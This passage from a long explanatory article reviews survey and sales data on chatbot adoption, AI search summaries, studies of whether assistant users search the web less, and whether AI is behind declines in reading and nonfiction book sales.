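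Younger adults are much more likely than older adults to use chatbots. In their February report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 use them, against 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. About half of adults under 50 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20% of those 65 and over.

People in their thirties and forties grew up with search engines or before them, but since 2024 they have nearly caught up with the under-30s in using assistants. This suggests that people pick up a useful tool at whatever age it becomes available, at least until about 50, which would weaken the argument that assistants will become the main way people get information because children are forming habits around them. The youngest adults also don't seem especially fond of AI. About 48% of those under 30 expect it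 to harm society over the next 20 years, a higher share than in any older group.

Chatbot use varies about as much with income as with age. Among upper-income Americans, 66% use chatbots, the same share as among under-30s, compared with 41% of lower-income Americans.

Of the half of adults who never use a chatbot, six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason. Fewer cite worries about privacy or accuracy, and fewer than a third cite not knowing how to use one. Only 21% think they are at least somewhat likely to use one within a year. If all of that 21% did, use would rise to about 60% of adults. But people are poor judges of their own future habits, and many may come across the technology inside something they already use.

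### News, the hard case

People use assistants least for news, which is also the subject pollsters have studied most, so headlines about polls give too low an impression of how much people use assistants overall. A model's training ends before today's events, so it has to search for them. People who follow the news also tend to have outlets they already trust, whereas few have a preferred publisher for practical questions such as how to remove a wine stain.

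Haner reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while the share who never do so fell from 75% to 65%. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. In the same survey, seven in ten adults got news through search engines at least sometimes, according to Reed (2026) in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*.

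The wording of a question can change these numbers a lot. When Pew asked US adults in February whether they ever use chatbots to get news, 13% said yes. When it asked in August how often they do, 35% chose an answer other than "never". Growth in use over six months can't explain much of that difference. The August question offered "rarely" as an answer, and many of the 20% who chose it would probably have said no to the February question.

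News habits change, but slowly. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* compares Pew's December 2025 poll on breaking news with one from 2018, and finds that the share of people who turn first to a search engine rose from 15% to 28%. If chatbots grew at that pace from their current 1%, only a small share of people would turn to them first for breaking news in the early 2030s.

Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveys, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Most of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe, all places where people already get much of their news through platforms rather than directly from publishers. Each week, 17% of the youngest respondents use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

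So far, chatbot use is higher among people who already follow the news closely. Among those who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots weekly, compared with 7% of those with little interest. The most common use is asking a follow-up question, which 42% of users report, and a third ask how reliable a news source is. People have to have read or heard a story before they can ask a follow-up question about it, so for these users the chatbot mostly complements the news, or at least is used alongside it.

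Only 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots, but 44% of users do, against 17% of non-users. Chatbot use is also higher in countries where people trust chatbots more, and this correlation is much stronger than it is for social media. The Reuters Institute attributes the difference to people choosing to ask a chatbot for news, whereas on social media they often come across news while doing something else. Using chatbots may also lead people to trust them.

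Only 4% of respondents to this survey say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story (1% in the United Kingdom), compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. The 4% is low mostly because few people use chatbots for news, so it is weak evidence of how curious those users are. The percentages include people who don't use chatbots for news, and only 9% of people did in the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked. Four out of nine is about 44%, so something like two-fifths to a half of users say they regularly go on to the source. The true share is likely lower, because people overstate their own diligence, and the sessions that Shi and colleagues recorded also suggest this.

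### AI answers that people didn't ask for

The largest number in the table of American habits, 77%, is for seeing AI summaries in search results, which requires no decision by the user. Eddy found that 59% of US adults see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. She notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Another 9% aren't sure how often they see them, which suggests that some people read machine-written text without knowing it.

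Older Americans also see AI summaries in search results less often than younger ones do, but more of them see the summaries regularly than use a chatbot at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reported in 2025 that 23% of adults aged 65 and over saw the summaries often or more frequently. A year later the share was 33%, according to Eddy's article, reprinted in Inland News Today (2026).

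A quarter of people who have seen AI search summaries call them extremely or very useful, and 58% have at least some trust in them, including 7% who trust them a lot. Distrust seems to keep people away from chatbots, because they have to decide to open one. But someone who distrusts AI summaries still sees them when using Google, and reading two sentences at the top of the page takes less effort than scrolling past them.

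Since Google's 2026 redesign, some queries lead straight into a conversational AI interface, according to a Pew Research Center newsletter. The Reuters Institute reports that Google mostly leaves AI Overviews off searches about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead. Overall, AI Overviews appear on about a fifth of results pages, and rarely where a summary wouldn't help, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

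For every 100 Google searches, about 20 show an AI Overview, and by OpenAI's figure ChatGPT runs about 20 web searches of its own. If both figures are right, 40 out of 120 searches, or a third, show the user an AI-written answer. With Stox's 12% for ChatGPT, it would be 32 out of 112, or 29%. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different dates. It counts AI Overviews even though many people ignore them, and it leaves out AI Mode, every other assistant, and the questions ChatGPT answers from memory. A third is a reasonable guess at how often people who look something up online now receive an AI-written answer, though far fewer than a third of them set out to get one.

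### Main for whom, and for what

Assistants are not a habitual first stop for news, since about 1% of people choose them however pollsters put the question. There is less evidence about everyday questions, because Pew asked whether people ever search for information with a chatbot, not whether they go there first. The people most likely to do so are the third of adults under 50 who use one daily. About half of that age group never look anything up with a chatbot, so assistants can't yet be the first stop for most of them, though they may well be for a large minority, especially for how-to questions. Counting AI Overviews as assistants would considerably raise the share of people who turn to assistants first.

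The claim that people read the answer and stop fits the evidence best, at least for ChatGPT, since so few of the desktop sessions that Shi and colleagues recorded led to an outside website. People who use assistants for news seem to behave differently, by their own accounts. They are more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify a story or learn about its source. But they follow the news keenly, and people who start using assistants for news later may check less.

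No group in these surveys has replaced search engines with assistants on any scale. Only 4% of US adults told Pew in August 2026 that they don't use search engines at all, so at most 4% have switched completely. The true share is probably lower, because some of those people have probably never used a search engine. The figure doesn't capture partial switching, such as when someone still uses Google every day but types half as many questions into it.

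## Do people who use assistants search the web less?

The research firm Gartner (2024) forecast a partial switch, with traditional search volume dropping 25% by 2026. Its analyst Alan Antin called AI products "substitute answer engines" that take queries people would otherwise have typed into a search engine. The forecast came in a press release that also advertised a Gartner marketing conference, and the research behind the forecast required a subscription, as Search Engine Land pointed out at the time. Gartner didn't give a starting year or define "traditional" search in the release, so nobody can test the forecast precisely.

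### Gartner's forecast and Google's totals

Taken at face value, the forecast that search would shrink by a quarter was wrong. Google has about 90% of search activity, so total search could hardly have shrunk that much while Google's volume grew. In October 2025 Google said that total queries had risen over the past year, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. A year later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search revenue rose 12% in the same quarter.

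Outsiders can't check Google's claims about queries. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* notes that Google gives no baseline and doesn't define a query in AI Mode. Gartner's forecast could still be right if AI Mode doesn't count as traditional search and handles a large share of queries. If Google's queries have grown by 10% since the forecast, from 100 to 110, AI Mode would have to handle 35 of the 110, or about a third, for traditional search to have fallen to 75. AI Mode handled 0.6% of the searches that researchers recorded from 1,100 American Chrome users in March 2026. Google has promoted it heavily since then, but its share would have had to grow more than fiftyfold to reach a third.

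In July 2026 PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the forecast was already out of date. The marketing agency Fractl had tracked about a million popular search phrases, each with at least 10,000 searches a month, and found that their volume had fallen 29% in a year. But Fractl also found that total demand for search hadn't shrunk. Someone who used to type "mortgage rates" and now types "what mortgage rate can I get with a small deposit" drops out of the count of popular phrases without searching any less. Queries of six to nine words are growing fastest, according to data cited in UCLA Anderson Review, so popular short phrases would lose volume even if people searched as much as before.

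Google's total number of searches is weak evidence of what assistant users do, because it includes everyone's searches. It can grow because more people come online, people without assistants search more, or AI answers prompt follow-up questions that each count as a query. If 100 households each made 35 searches a week, and ten of them took up an assistant and cut their searches by 39%, the largest average fall in the studies below, those ten would together make about 137 fewer searches a week. The other 90 could cancel that out with about one and a half extra searches each.

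By the same arithmetic, Gartner's forecast of a 25% drop was ambitious. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day. If they had searched as much as everyone else and then all cut their searches by 39%, total searches would be about 9% lower than otherwise. A 25% drop would need nearly two-thirds of all searchers to cut back that much.

### Following the same households

To see how habits change, researchers need records of the same people before and after they start using an assistant. Shi and colleagues had such records from a panel run by the measurement company Comscore. They analyzed searching in the 45,386 households that opened at least four web pages in every month from October 2024 to July 2025, counting how many Google, Bing and Yahoo results pages each household loaded per week. The records contain web addresses and times, so they could see that a household had opened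 ChatGPT but not what its members had asked.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, they first follow households as they take up ChatGPT. A household counts as an adopter from the first of at least three weeks in a row in which it used ChatGPT, which screens out people who tried it once. This gave them 1,008 adopters. People who never take up ChatGPT may differ from adopters in all sorts of ways, so the researchers compared each group of adopters with households that adopted later in the period:

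*effect = (change in adopters' weekly searches since the week before they adopted) − (change over the same weeks among households that had not yet adopted)*

Suppose adopters' searches fall from 35 a week to 30, while later adopters' searches rise from 35 to 37. The estimated effect is −5 − 2 = −7, or seven fewer searches a week. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' searches by the same amount, such as a public holiday.

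Before they adopted ChatGPT, these households made about 35 searches a week. In the week of adoption and the three after it, they made 8.8 more a week than expected from the comparison, a rise of 25%. Over weeks 4 to 19 they made 5.7 fewer, a fall of 16%, and over weeks 20 to 30 they made 13.8 fewer, a fall of about 39%. Given the last estimate's standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. That estimate also comes mostly from the 366 households that adopted before February 5, 2025, because the records end before most of the others reached week 20.

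The early rise may occur because people tend to start using ChatGPT when they have a particular need for information. Someone with a dissertation to write or a new diagnosis to understand will search more and may also try an assistant. Once the need passes, that person's searches return to normal even if ChatGPT replaced none of them. If the need had already begun in the week before adoption, which serves as the baseline, the return to normal would look like a fall caused by ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues found no significant sign that adopters' searches were diverging from the comparison group's before adoption, but such tests can miss modest differences.

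### What happened when OpenAI opened up search

OpenAI, not individual households, decided when ChatGPT could search the web. It opened the feature to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to free users with an account on December 16, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025. If searches fall right after one of these dates, and only in households that gained the feature, a dissertation deadline is unlikely to explain the drop.

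In the November version, which uses the February date, Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. Both groups already used AI, so they should be more alike than users and non-users are. Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households used ChatGPT about 0.12 more sessions a week than before. Their conventional searches showed no detectable change, with an estimate of 0.00 and a margin of nearly four searches a week in either direction.

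That average may combine different changes among light and heavy searchers. Among households that had made up to 18.5 searches a week, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or about 36%. Among heavier searchers, they rose by an estimated 2.9 a week, which could easily be due to chance. The light searchers had made only about ten searches a week, so a 36% cut among them would lower the whole group's searches by at most 13%.

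Light and heavy searchers seem to want different things from Google. Before the change, light searchers sent a larger share of their clicks to online tools, such as Microsoft Math Solver, and a smaller share to social media. ChatGPT can solve a math problem, but people still have to go to YouTube to watch a particular video. Search clicks to tool websites fell by an estimated 46%, but this result disappears under an alternative statistical method.

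The 36% figure needs caution because the light searchers' ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week. That is one extra session every nine weeks, which could not replace the roughly 34 searches they dropped over the same period. Households may have put more of their questions into sessions they would have had anyway, or the records may miss much of the use by people without accounts. In July 2025 alone, 936 households in the panel sent or began to send a message without logging in, but the records used to count sessions included only 348 such households in the whole ten months. Shi and colleagues also chose their method and the split between light and heavy searchers after comparing alternatives, and they call the results exploratory.

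Households that started using ChatGPT on or after the February date cut their searches sooner than earlier adopters did. Over weeks 4 to 19 they made 14.8 fewer searches a week, while the earlier adopters' searches had barely changed by then. This would make sense if an assistant that can look things up replaces Google faster than one that can't. But only 54 of the later adopters were still being tracked at week 19. When the researchers counted only those households in the later group, the gap between the two groups over the first 20 weeks shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

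### Where the 9.4% figure comes from

News coverage of this research usually gives different figures. PPC Land and Search Engine Journal both reported that access to ChatGPT's search cut conventional searches by 9.4%, and that the reduction grew to 17% after 20 weeks. Those figures come from the July 2026 version, titled *Answering Without Referring*, and Shi and colleagues no longer report them as their result.

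In the July version, the researchers pooled all three dates on which OpenAI released ChatGPT search, which gave them 3,882 households that gained the feature. Compared with households that had no history of using ChatGPT or Claude, these households made 3.14 fewer web searches a week, a fall of about 9% from an average of 33.5. The researchers warned, however, that people who already use AI may have been changing their habits anyway. When they compared two groups who both already used ChatGPT, one of which gained search in December and the other only in February, the fall was 4.9%, or 8.2% after 20 weeks. They took the smaller figure as a sign that comparisons with non-users pick up differences in who adopts AI.

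The November version replaces the pooled design with two comparisons. The comparison with later adopters gives the 39%, and the comparison with Gemini users gives no detectable change. They measure the effects of different things on different households, so neither result is a corrected version of the 9.4%. The Gemini comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of three searches a week.

The July findings about types of website didn't hold up either. Much of the coverage repeated the finding that search clicks to reference sites had fallen by 26.5%, but in November Shi and colleagues declined to interpret that drop because the two groups had already been diverging before the February date.

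The share of ChatGPT sessions that lead to an outside website hardly changed between versions of the paper, from 5.2% to 5.4%, and stayed far below the rate for Google queries. In the July version, the researchers also checked whether the gap comes from the kind of people who use ChatGPT by looking only at weeks in which the same household used both services. The gap persisted, with rates of 8.1% for ChatGPT and 39.6% for Google, although people may still bring ChatGPT the questions that need no website. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it in ten months, compared with a tenth of those that used Google.

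The rate is about 12% when the household's other browsing around that time is technical or academic, and 4% when the household opened nothing else. Even at 12%, someone who asks ChatGPT a question instead of Google is much less likely to end up on another website.

### Two earlier studies

Shi and colleagues took their method of tracking adopters from *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025). That study followed 2,041 Americans who started using ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard between November 2022 and October 2023. It found no detectable change for about 20 weeks. From week 20 to week 47, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7%. ChatGPT mostly answered from its training then, so an assistant can apparently replace some searches without being able to search the web.

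According to UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as a learning period, in which users had to find out which questions a chatbot handled well before they stopped checking its answers on Google. The Review also concludes that people kept using search to find particular websites but stopped asking it questions. The evidence for that contrast is thin, because searches containing question words fell by a third and searches that consisted only of a website's name fell by 30%. The second fall wasn't statistically significant, but adopters made less than one such search a week, so the researchers could hardly have detected it.

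Some of the study's other estimates are implausibly large. Among adopters who used education websites, requests to online learning platforms fell by an estimated 124 a week, which is impossible because they had averaged only 56 a week before adoption. An estimate like this can arise if the comparison group's use rises at the same time, and the people who had still not adopted by September 2023 may have included many students starting a new school year. If students also search more in term time, the school calendar would exaggerate the estimated fall in searching as well.

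Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, seem to disagree with both other teams. They followed 4,394 desktop users who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and found that searches rose around the time of adoption and then gradually declined. They made no firm claim about a lasting effect because the estimates for weeks 8 to 12 were too noisy. Adopters also visited more different websites, and this increase lasted. Weeks with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more searches than weeks with none, probably because people do more of both in busy weeks.

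Their second dataset includes the text of the questions, which Comscore's records lack. In 2025 they recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users, recruited mostly through Facebook advertisements. Most chatbot use took place alongside search. In sessions where someone moved from one to the other and didn't return, 60% of the moves were from search to the chatbot. About 60% of the requests for information were for an explanation or a concept, and only about 4% were for a simple fact. In many sessions, chatbots therefore seem to complement search, with people finding material on Google and then asking the chatbot to make sense of it.

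### Reconciling the results

| | Adopters | When they adopted | First weeks | From week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 | no detectable change | 21.7% fewer searches |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | brief rise, then decline | not followed |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,008 | late Oct 2024 to July 2025 | 25% more, then 16% fewer | about 39% fewer searches |

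Much of the disagreement comes from how long each team followed people. Gholami and colleagues followed them for 12 weeks after adoption, but both other teams found the clearest fall in searching after week 20. The brief rise that Gholami and colleagues found also appears in the newest data. The first month of Shi and colleagues' results, taken alone, would suggest that ChatGPT makes people search more.

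The type of user matters too. The households that gained ChatGPT's search feature in February 2025 had used ChatGPT before, and may already have moved to it all the questions they were going to move. The new feature would then add little, even if ChatGPT had changed their habits months earlier. Heavy searchers, who use Google largely to reach particular sites, seem to have less searching to move to ChatGPT than people who search occasionally to get something done.

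People probably search the web more for the first few weeks after they start using an assistant, and less after about five months. The two longer studies found that searches fell by a fifth to two-fifths, but the true effect is probably smaller, because the timing of adoption could exaggerate the fall in both.

All the long-run evidence comes from desktop computers in the United States, but most AI use happens in phone apps. In these records, a household that moves its searches from a laptop to a phone looks the same as one that searches less. The newest data end in July 2025, before ChatGPT gained its latest 500 million weekly users and before AI Mode reached its present scale. Later adopters may be less keen and change their search habits more slowly, or they may change faster because the assistants they start with are much better.

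People also choose when to adopt assistants, which matching can't fully correct for but random assignment can. In the March 2026 experiment, which was mainly about clicks to websites, researchers sent one group's Google searches to AI Mode, and that group's search sessions fell by about 0.9 a day from an average of 4.0. But the experiment lasted a week, and the fall among people who chose to use assistants took about five months to become clear.

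## Are people reading fewer books because of AI?

Shi and colleagues could estimate ChatGPT's effect on searching because they had records of the same households before and after they started using it, but no published study appears to measure whether using an assistant changes how many books a person buys or reads. The evidence is reading surveys and sales figures, so the case for or against AI as a cause depends on whether their timing and pattern fit.

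### A decline older than ChatGPT

The best long record of reading in the United States comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people to recount everything they did the day before. Most other surveys ask what people read over the past year. People remember that badly, and many overstate it because they think they ought to read. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed diaries from 236,270 people aged 15 and over, covering 2003 to 2023 except 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews.

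In 2004, 28% of people who filled in diaries had read for pleasure on the day they described, compared with 16% in 2023. The share fell by about 3% a year, a rate that would bring it from 28% to 15.7% over those nineteen years, so reading in ChatGPT's first full year was about where the older trend was heading. AI can't have caused a decline that was nearly two decades old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the diaries stop too early to show whether AI has made the decline faster since.

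The average time Americans spent reading also fell, from 23 minutes a day in 2004 to 16 in 2023. It had already dropped to 16 by 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *This chart shows how reading for pleasure is declining in the US* (2022). The decline comes from fewer people reading, since those who still read spent 97 minutes on days when they read in 2023, up from 83 in 2003.

"Reading" in these diaries includes magazines, newspapers and audiobooks, so some of the fall may have little to do with books. Surveys about books give conflicting results. Bone and colleagues cite a federal arts survey in which the share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022, and Pew polls in which the share who had read any book stayed near 75% from 2011 to 2021. They attribute such conflicts to poor memory, people's wish to look like readers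 and differences in method, which is a good reason to prefer the diaries.

In the late 1970s, 60% of Americans aged 17 and 18 read a book or magazine every day. By 2016, before chatbots like ChatGPT, only 16% did. Today's young adults are the heaviest users of chatbots, so a poll taken now would find that the people who use AI most read little, but most of that gap would exist without AI.

Adults also rarely read with children. In 2023, 2% did so on the day they described, although about a fifth of the people surveyed over the whole period had a child under nine with them that day. The share who read with children hasn't changed detectably in twenty years, so it can't explain why fewer adults read now, but it is a poor sign for how many will read later.

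Leisure reading in Canada also began to decline long before ChatGPT, but among older people. *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* compares surveys from 1986 to 2015 and finds that leisure reading fell by about 18 minutes a day among people aged 50 to 64 and 12 minutes among those 65 and over, but hardly changed among younger adults.

In the United Kingdom, 52% of people aged 55 and over called themselves regular readers in 2026, down from 62% in 2024, according to surveys by the charity The Reading Agency reported in The Bookseller's *The Reading Agency finds ‘worrying, sustained’ decline in reading among over 55s* (2026). The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but the age group makes that less likely. Chatbot use in the United States is much more common among the young, and if the same is true in Britain, assistants should have drawn younger people away from books first.

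### Book sales since the pandemic

Sales have held up much better than reading. The research firm Circana runs BookScan, which counts printed books sold at the outlets that report to it. According to Publishers Weekly, BookScan counted 839.7 million copies sold in the United States in 2021, a peak, and 762.4 million in 2025. All of that 9% fall had happened by 2023. Sales rose 0.5% in 2024 and 0.3% in 2025, while the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third to a half.

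Sales in other countries look similar or better. Canadians bought nearly 48 million printed books in 2025, about as many as the year before, according to Publishers Weekly. In Britain, print sales in 2026 passed £1 billion earlier in the year than ever before, thanks to strong fiction sales, according to The Bookseller's *A record year looms as print sales pass £1bn*. Irmscher's *Not Post-Literate Yet* (2026) calls reports of the death of reading exaggerated, and the sales figures support that view. But they don't contradict the diaries, because a shrinking group of keen readers can buy as many books as a larger, more casual group once did, and people don't finish many of the books they buy.

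Nonfiction is doing worse than fiction, and the gap widened sharply at the start of 2026. In the United States, adult nonfiction sales fell 0.5% in 2024 and 1.5% in 2025, while adult fiction sales rose almost 5% and then 1%. In the first quarter of 2026, nonfiction fell 8.8% and fiction 0.8%, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). British nonfiction sales fell 4.9% in value in 2025, to £790.6 million, the fifth-lowest total on record according to The Bookseller.

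Publishers' revenue is more encouraging. *With Three Quarters in the Books, U.S. Publishing Revenue Up 6.4%* (Albanese, 2026) reports that adult fiction revenue rose 12.7% and adult nonfiction revenue 1.2% in the first nine months of 2026, based on figures the Association of American Publishers collects from about 1,400 publishers. The association counts revenue from every format, while BookScan counts printed copies, and the association's figures run six months further into the year. Nonfiction may have recovered after a bad winter, or publishers may be earning more on each of fewer copies. The number of copies sold is better evidence of whether people are giving up books, though revenue matters more for whether publishers can afford to keep producing them.

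### What an AI effect would look like

If AI assistants were leading people to read fewer books, sales should have fallen below their earlier trend after 2022. The shortfall should be largest for books that people consult, such as travel guides, manuals and advice books, and small for novels. The people who use assistants most should also have cut back most on books.

The first two signs can go into one calculation, similar to the one Shi and colleagues used for searches:

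*AI effect = (change in growth of replaceable books after 2022) − (change in growth of fiction over the same years)*

Suppose travel guides were falling 4% a year before 2022 and 12% a year afterwards, while fiction went from growing 3% a year to growing 1%. The growth rate dropped by eight points for travel guides and two for fiction, so the estimated effect is the difference, −6 points a year.

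The subtraction can't remove causes that affect only fiction or only nonfiction. Free video tutorials compete with manuals but hardly at all with novels, so the calculation would count their effect as AI's. BookTok, the community of readers on TikTok, has helped fiction, and in any year when it raised sales of novels, nonfiction would look worse by comparison.

Sales of many of these books were already falling before AI assistants arrived. British sales of travel books fell 19% between 2012 and 2017, or about 4% a year, according to The Bookseller, which mentioned terrorism and a weak pound among the causes. Only a faster fall than that could count as evidence that AI assistants are reducing sales. The trade press mostly publishes year-on-year changes for selected categories, so outsiders can't make the full comparison, though Circana could.

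### The books an assistant could replace

The changes that are public match the prediction in some categories and contradict it in others. The table gives US print sales in copies.

| Category | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | down 10% or more (first nine months) | no increase |
| Health, fitness and medicine | down 10% or more (first nine months) | no increase |
| Home and gardening | | −24.4% |
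| Self-help | +14.7% | −26.3% |
| Crafts, hobbies, antiques and games | +7.7% (first nine months) | +9.6% |
| Business and economics | −3.9% | no increase |
| Biography and memoir | −7% | no increase |
| Religion | +5.4% | +1.6% |
| Adult fiction | +1% | −0.8% |

The nine-month figures come from Publishers Weekly (2025), and the others come from its reports on the full year and the first quarter. One would expect assistants to hurt travel and health books, since a fifth of American adults already use chatbots for medical advice. The same is true of gardening books, because a gardener can photograph yellowing tomato leaves and ask an assistant what is wrong, which is easier than looking through a manual.

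Sales in several categories don't fit the idea that AI is replacing books. Craft books have kept growing, even allowing for the games in that category, although an assistant can explain a knitting stitch. Recipes are among the easiest things to get from a chatbot, yet a Circana analyst told a booksellers' conference that "comfort cooking" and trusted names such as America's Test Kitchen had led nonfiction in 2025 (Publishers Weekly, 2026). Biographies lost sales that year, though hardly anyone who wants to read a memoir would accept a summary. Bible sales reached a 21-year high.

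The fall in self-help sales is the one most often blamed on AI, but it is also the hardest to interpret because one book affected it so much. Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* sold 2.8 million copies in 2025. Its first-quarter sales fell from 962,000 that year to 360,000 in 2026, while those of James Clear's *Atomic Habits* fell from 253,000 to 151,000. Without these two books, adult nonfiction sales would have fallen 7.8% instead of 8.8%. The decline of these two books therefore explains a good part of the fall in self-help but little of the fall in nonfiction as a whole.

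The strongest claim that AI is responsible comes from Tim Ferriss, whose advice books include *The 4-Hour Workweek*. US print sales of his five titles, which he published on tim.blog (2026), fell 5% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. In 2026 they were on course to fall another 57%, which would leave them about 80% below 2022. He describes *The 4-Hour Body* as partly a "lookup table" for questions such as how to sleep better or lose fat. A free chatbot trained on thousands of such books now answers the same questions in seconds and adjusts the answer to the user's weight, schedule and injuries.

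The explanation is plausible, and Ferriss knows his readers better than outsiders do. But in 2025, when his sales nearly halved, Americans bought 14.7% more self-help books than the year before, and British sales of personal development books rose 13.5%. People were still paying for printed advice, though Robbins accounted for much of the American rise. Ferriss's books are old, and one of them was briefly popular on TikTok in 2024, which would make any following year look bad. He mentions that popularity, along with changes in what Amazon stocks, but dismisses all such explanations as "fancy-talk and wishful thinking".

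Sales in the first months of 2026 are better evidence for his view. He estimated that sales for the biggest names in self-help were down 40% to 60% from the year before, and sales of *Atomic Habits* fell by 40% in the first quarter. That book came out in 2018 and had sold steadily for years, so the fall can't be the usual drop after a launch. But one quarter is a short time, and a book that has sold so many copies may be running out of new buyers.

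Computing books ought to show the effect earliest, since programmers were among the first to use assistants heavily. The programming blog unix.foo argues that chatbots have ruined this market, and notes that the trade's annual reports no longer mention computing books by name. Its main figure is a 22.3% fall in publishers' revenue from professional books in August 2025, but that is a single month in a category that also includes law, medicine and business. Over the first nine months of 2026, revenue from professional and scholarly books rose 1.0%, despite a 5.1% fall in September. Sales of computing books could still have collapsed within that total, but oddly there is no public sales figure for them, even though they are the clearest test case.

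British sales of specialist nonfiction, which includes much academic and professional publishing, fell below £100 million in 2025, the third record low in a row. Sales fell in 62 of the category's 73 subdivisions. The Bookseller attributes this to universities' long move from print to digital texts, which began well before ChatGPT was released.

The categories together suggest that assistants may have started to reduce sales of advice and how-to books in 2025 or early 2026. Any effect on the whole market is still small. American adults bought about 5.5 million fewer nonfiction books in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Even if AI caused the entire drop, it would equal about 3% of the print copies publishers sold in the first quarter of 2025.

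### Whether heavy users read less

Nobody has published a comparison of reading among heavy users of assistants and similar people who use them less, which would be the most telling evidence. The available evidence weakly suggests that AI isn't the cause. Better-off Americans are much more likely than poorer ones to use chatbots, and they are also more likely to read. In 2023, people in the highest income group were 1.47 times as likely to read on a given day as those in the lowest, and people with postgraduate degrees were 2.79 times as likely as those who had at most finished high school. Both gaps had widened since 2003. If assistants were causing their heaviest users to read less, the gaps should eventually narrow, but data that end in 2023 could barely show the start of that change.

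Measuring reading for pleasure could also miss AI's effect on practical books. Someone who asks ChatGPT about tomato leaves and never buys another gardening manual, but still reads novels, would count as a reader in every survey. AI could end demand for several kinds of book without changing the number of people who read on an average day.

A bookseller with a loyalty scheme could settle much of this by asking customers when they began using an assistant, then comparing their purchases before and after with those of customers who began later. If the average customer bought one how-to book a year, a thousand people in each group would probably be enough to detect a 30% drop. Shi and colleagues had about that many adopters. As in their study, the timing of adoption could mislead, because a new job or a new baby can change both what someone asks an assistant and what they read.

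### Rival explanations

The end of the pandemic boom explains most of the drop in total sales since 2021. People stuck at home bought more books, and sales have since settled above their pre-pandemic level. The end of the boom can't easily explain poor nonfiction sales in early 2026, because total sales had been steady for two years by then.

Phones and video are a much more likely cause of the long decline in reading. Social media and streaming compete for the same evening hours, which is the time effect Hagen described. Bone and colleagues discuss this as a possible cause and cite Spanish research in which people who watched more television read fewer books, but they didn't test this explanation. In a poll reported in CBS News' *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books*, many people said they were spending more time on screens, but many also said they were doing more physical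 activity.

Podcasts compete more directly with nonfiction. Forshaw, in *What's causing the non-fiction slump?*, relays the argument that commuters can learn about a subject from podcasts and save the £15 a book would cost. A free chatbot offers the same savings in money and time. She adds that purchases of nonfiction audiobooks have almost doubled in five years, so some readers may have moved from print to audio. That shift can't fully explain what is happening in the United States, where publishers' revenue from adult nonfiction audiobooks fell 5.9% in 2025, and from nonfiction e-books 2%, according to Publishers Weekly. Ferriss calls podcasts and YouTube "relative rounding errors" next to AI but gives no figures for them.

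deLone (2026), in *The Nonfiction Book Market is Collapsing*, dates the trouble to about 2015, long before ChatGPT. In that year 19 of the 25 bestselling hardcovers in the United States were nonfiction, and in 2025 only 7 were. deLone, a book editor, blames a loss of trust in experts, and cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who trust the media fell from 40% to 28% in five years. The dates are hard for an AI explanation to get around. But a list of bestsellers mostly measures hits, and nonfiction as a whole still outsold fiction by more than 13 million printed copies in the first quarter of 2026. Distrust of the media also seems an unlikely reason to stop buying gardening books.

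Tajja Isen, in The Walrus' *Nonfiction Is Struggling. Publishers Are Making It Worse* (2026), blames publishers' own decisions. Caroline Sanderson of The Bookseller, whom Forshaw quotes, says one very successful book, such as Prince Harry's *Spare*, can shift the figures for the whole of nonfiction, which applies to nearly every figure here.

AI may also be reducing writers' income without reducing the number of people who read books. Authors can now produce a novel with a language model for almost no money, and monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and Liu (2026) ran AI-detection software over 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon and matched them with daily sales. Between 2023 and mid-2026, the number of these books that sold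 at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by more than half. A romance novelist whose income has halved might reasonably blame AI. But romance is in the part of the market that assistants threaten least, and her readers are buying other novels, some of them largely machine-written, instead of turning to ChatGPT.

### Assigned reading

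Students are probably more tempted than other readers to use an assistant instead of reading a book. They didn't choose the book, and often they need only enough of it to get through a seminar or an essay. Printed study guides served the same purpose for decades, but they covered a limited list of classics. An assistant will summarise almost any set text, fit the summary to the essay question and answer follow-ups, often for free.

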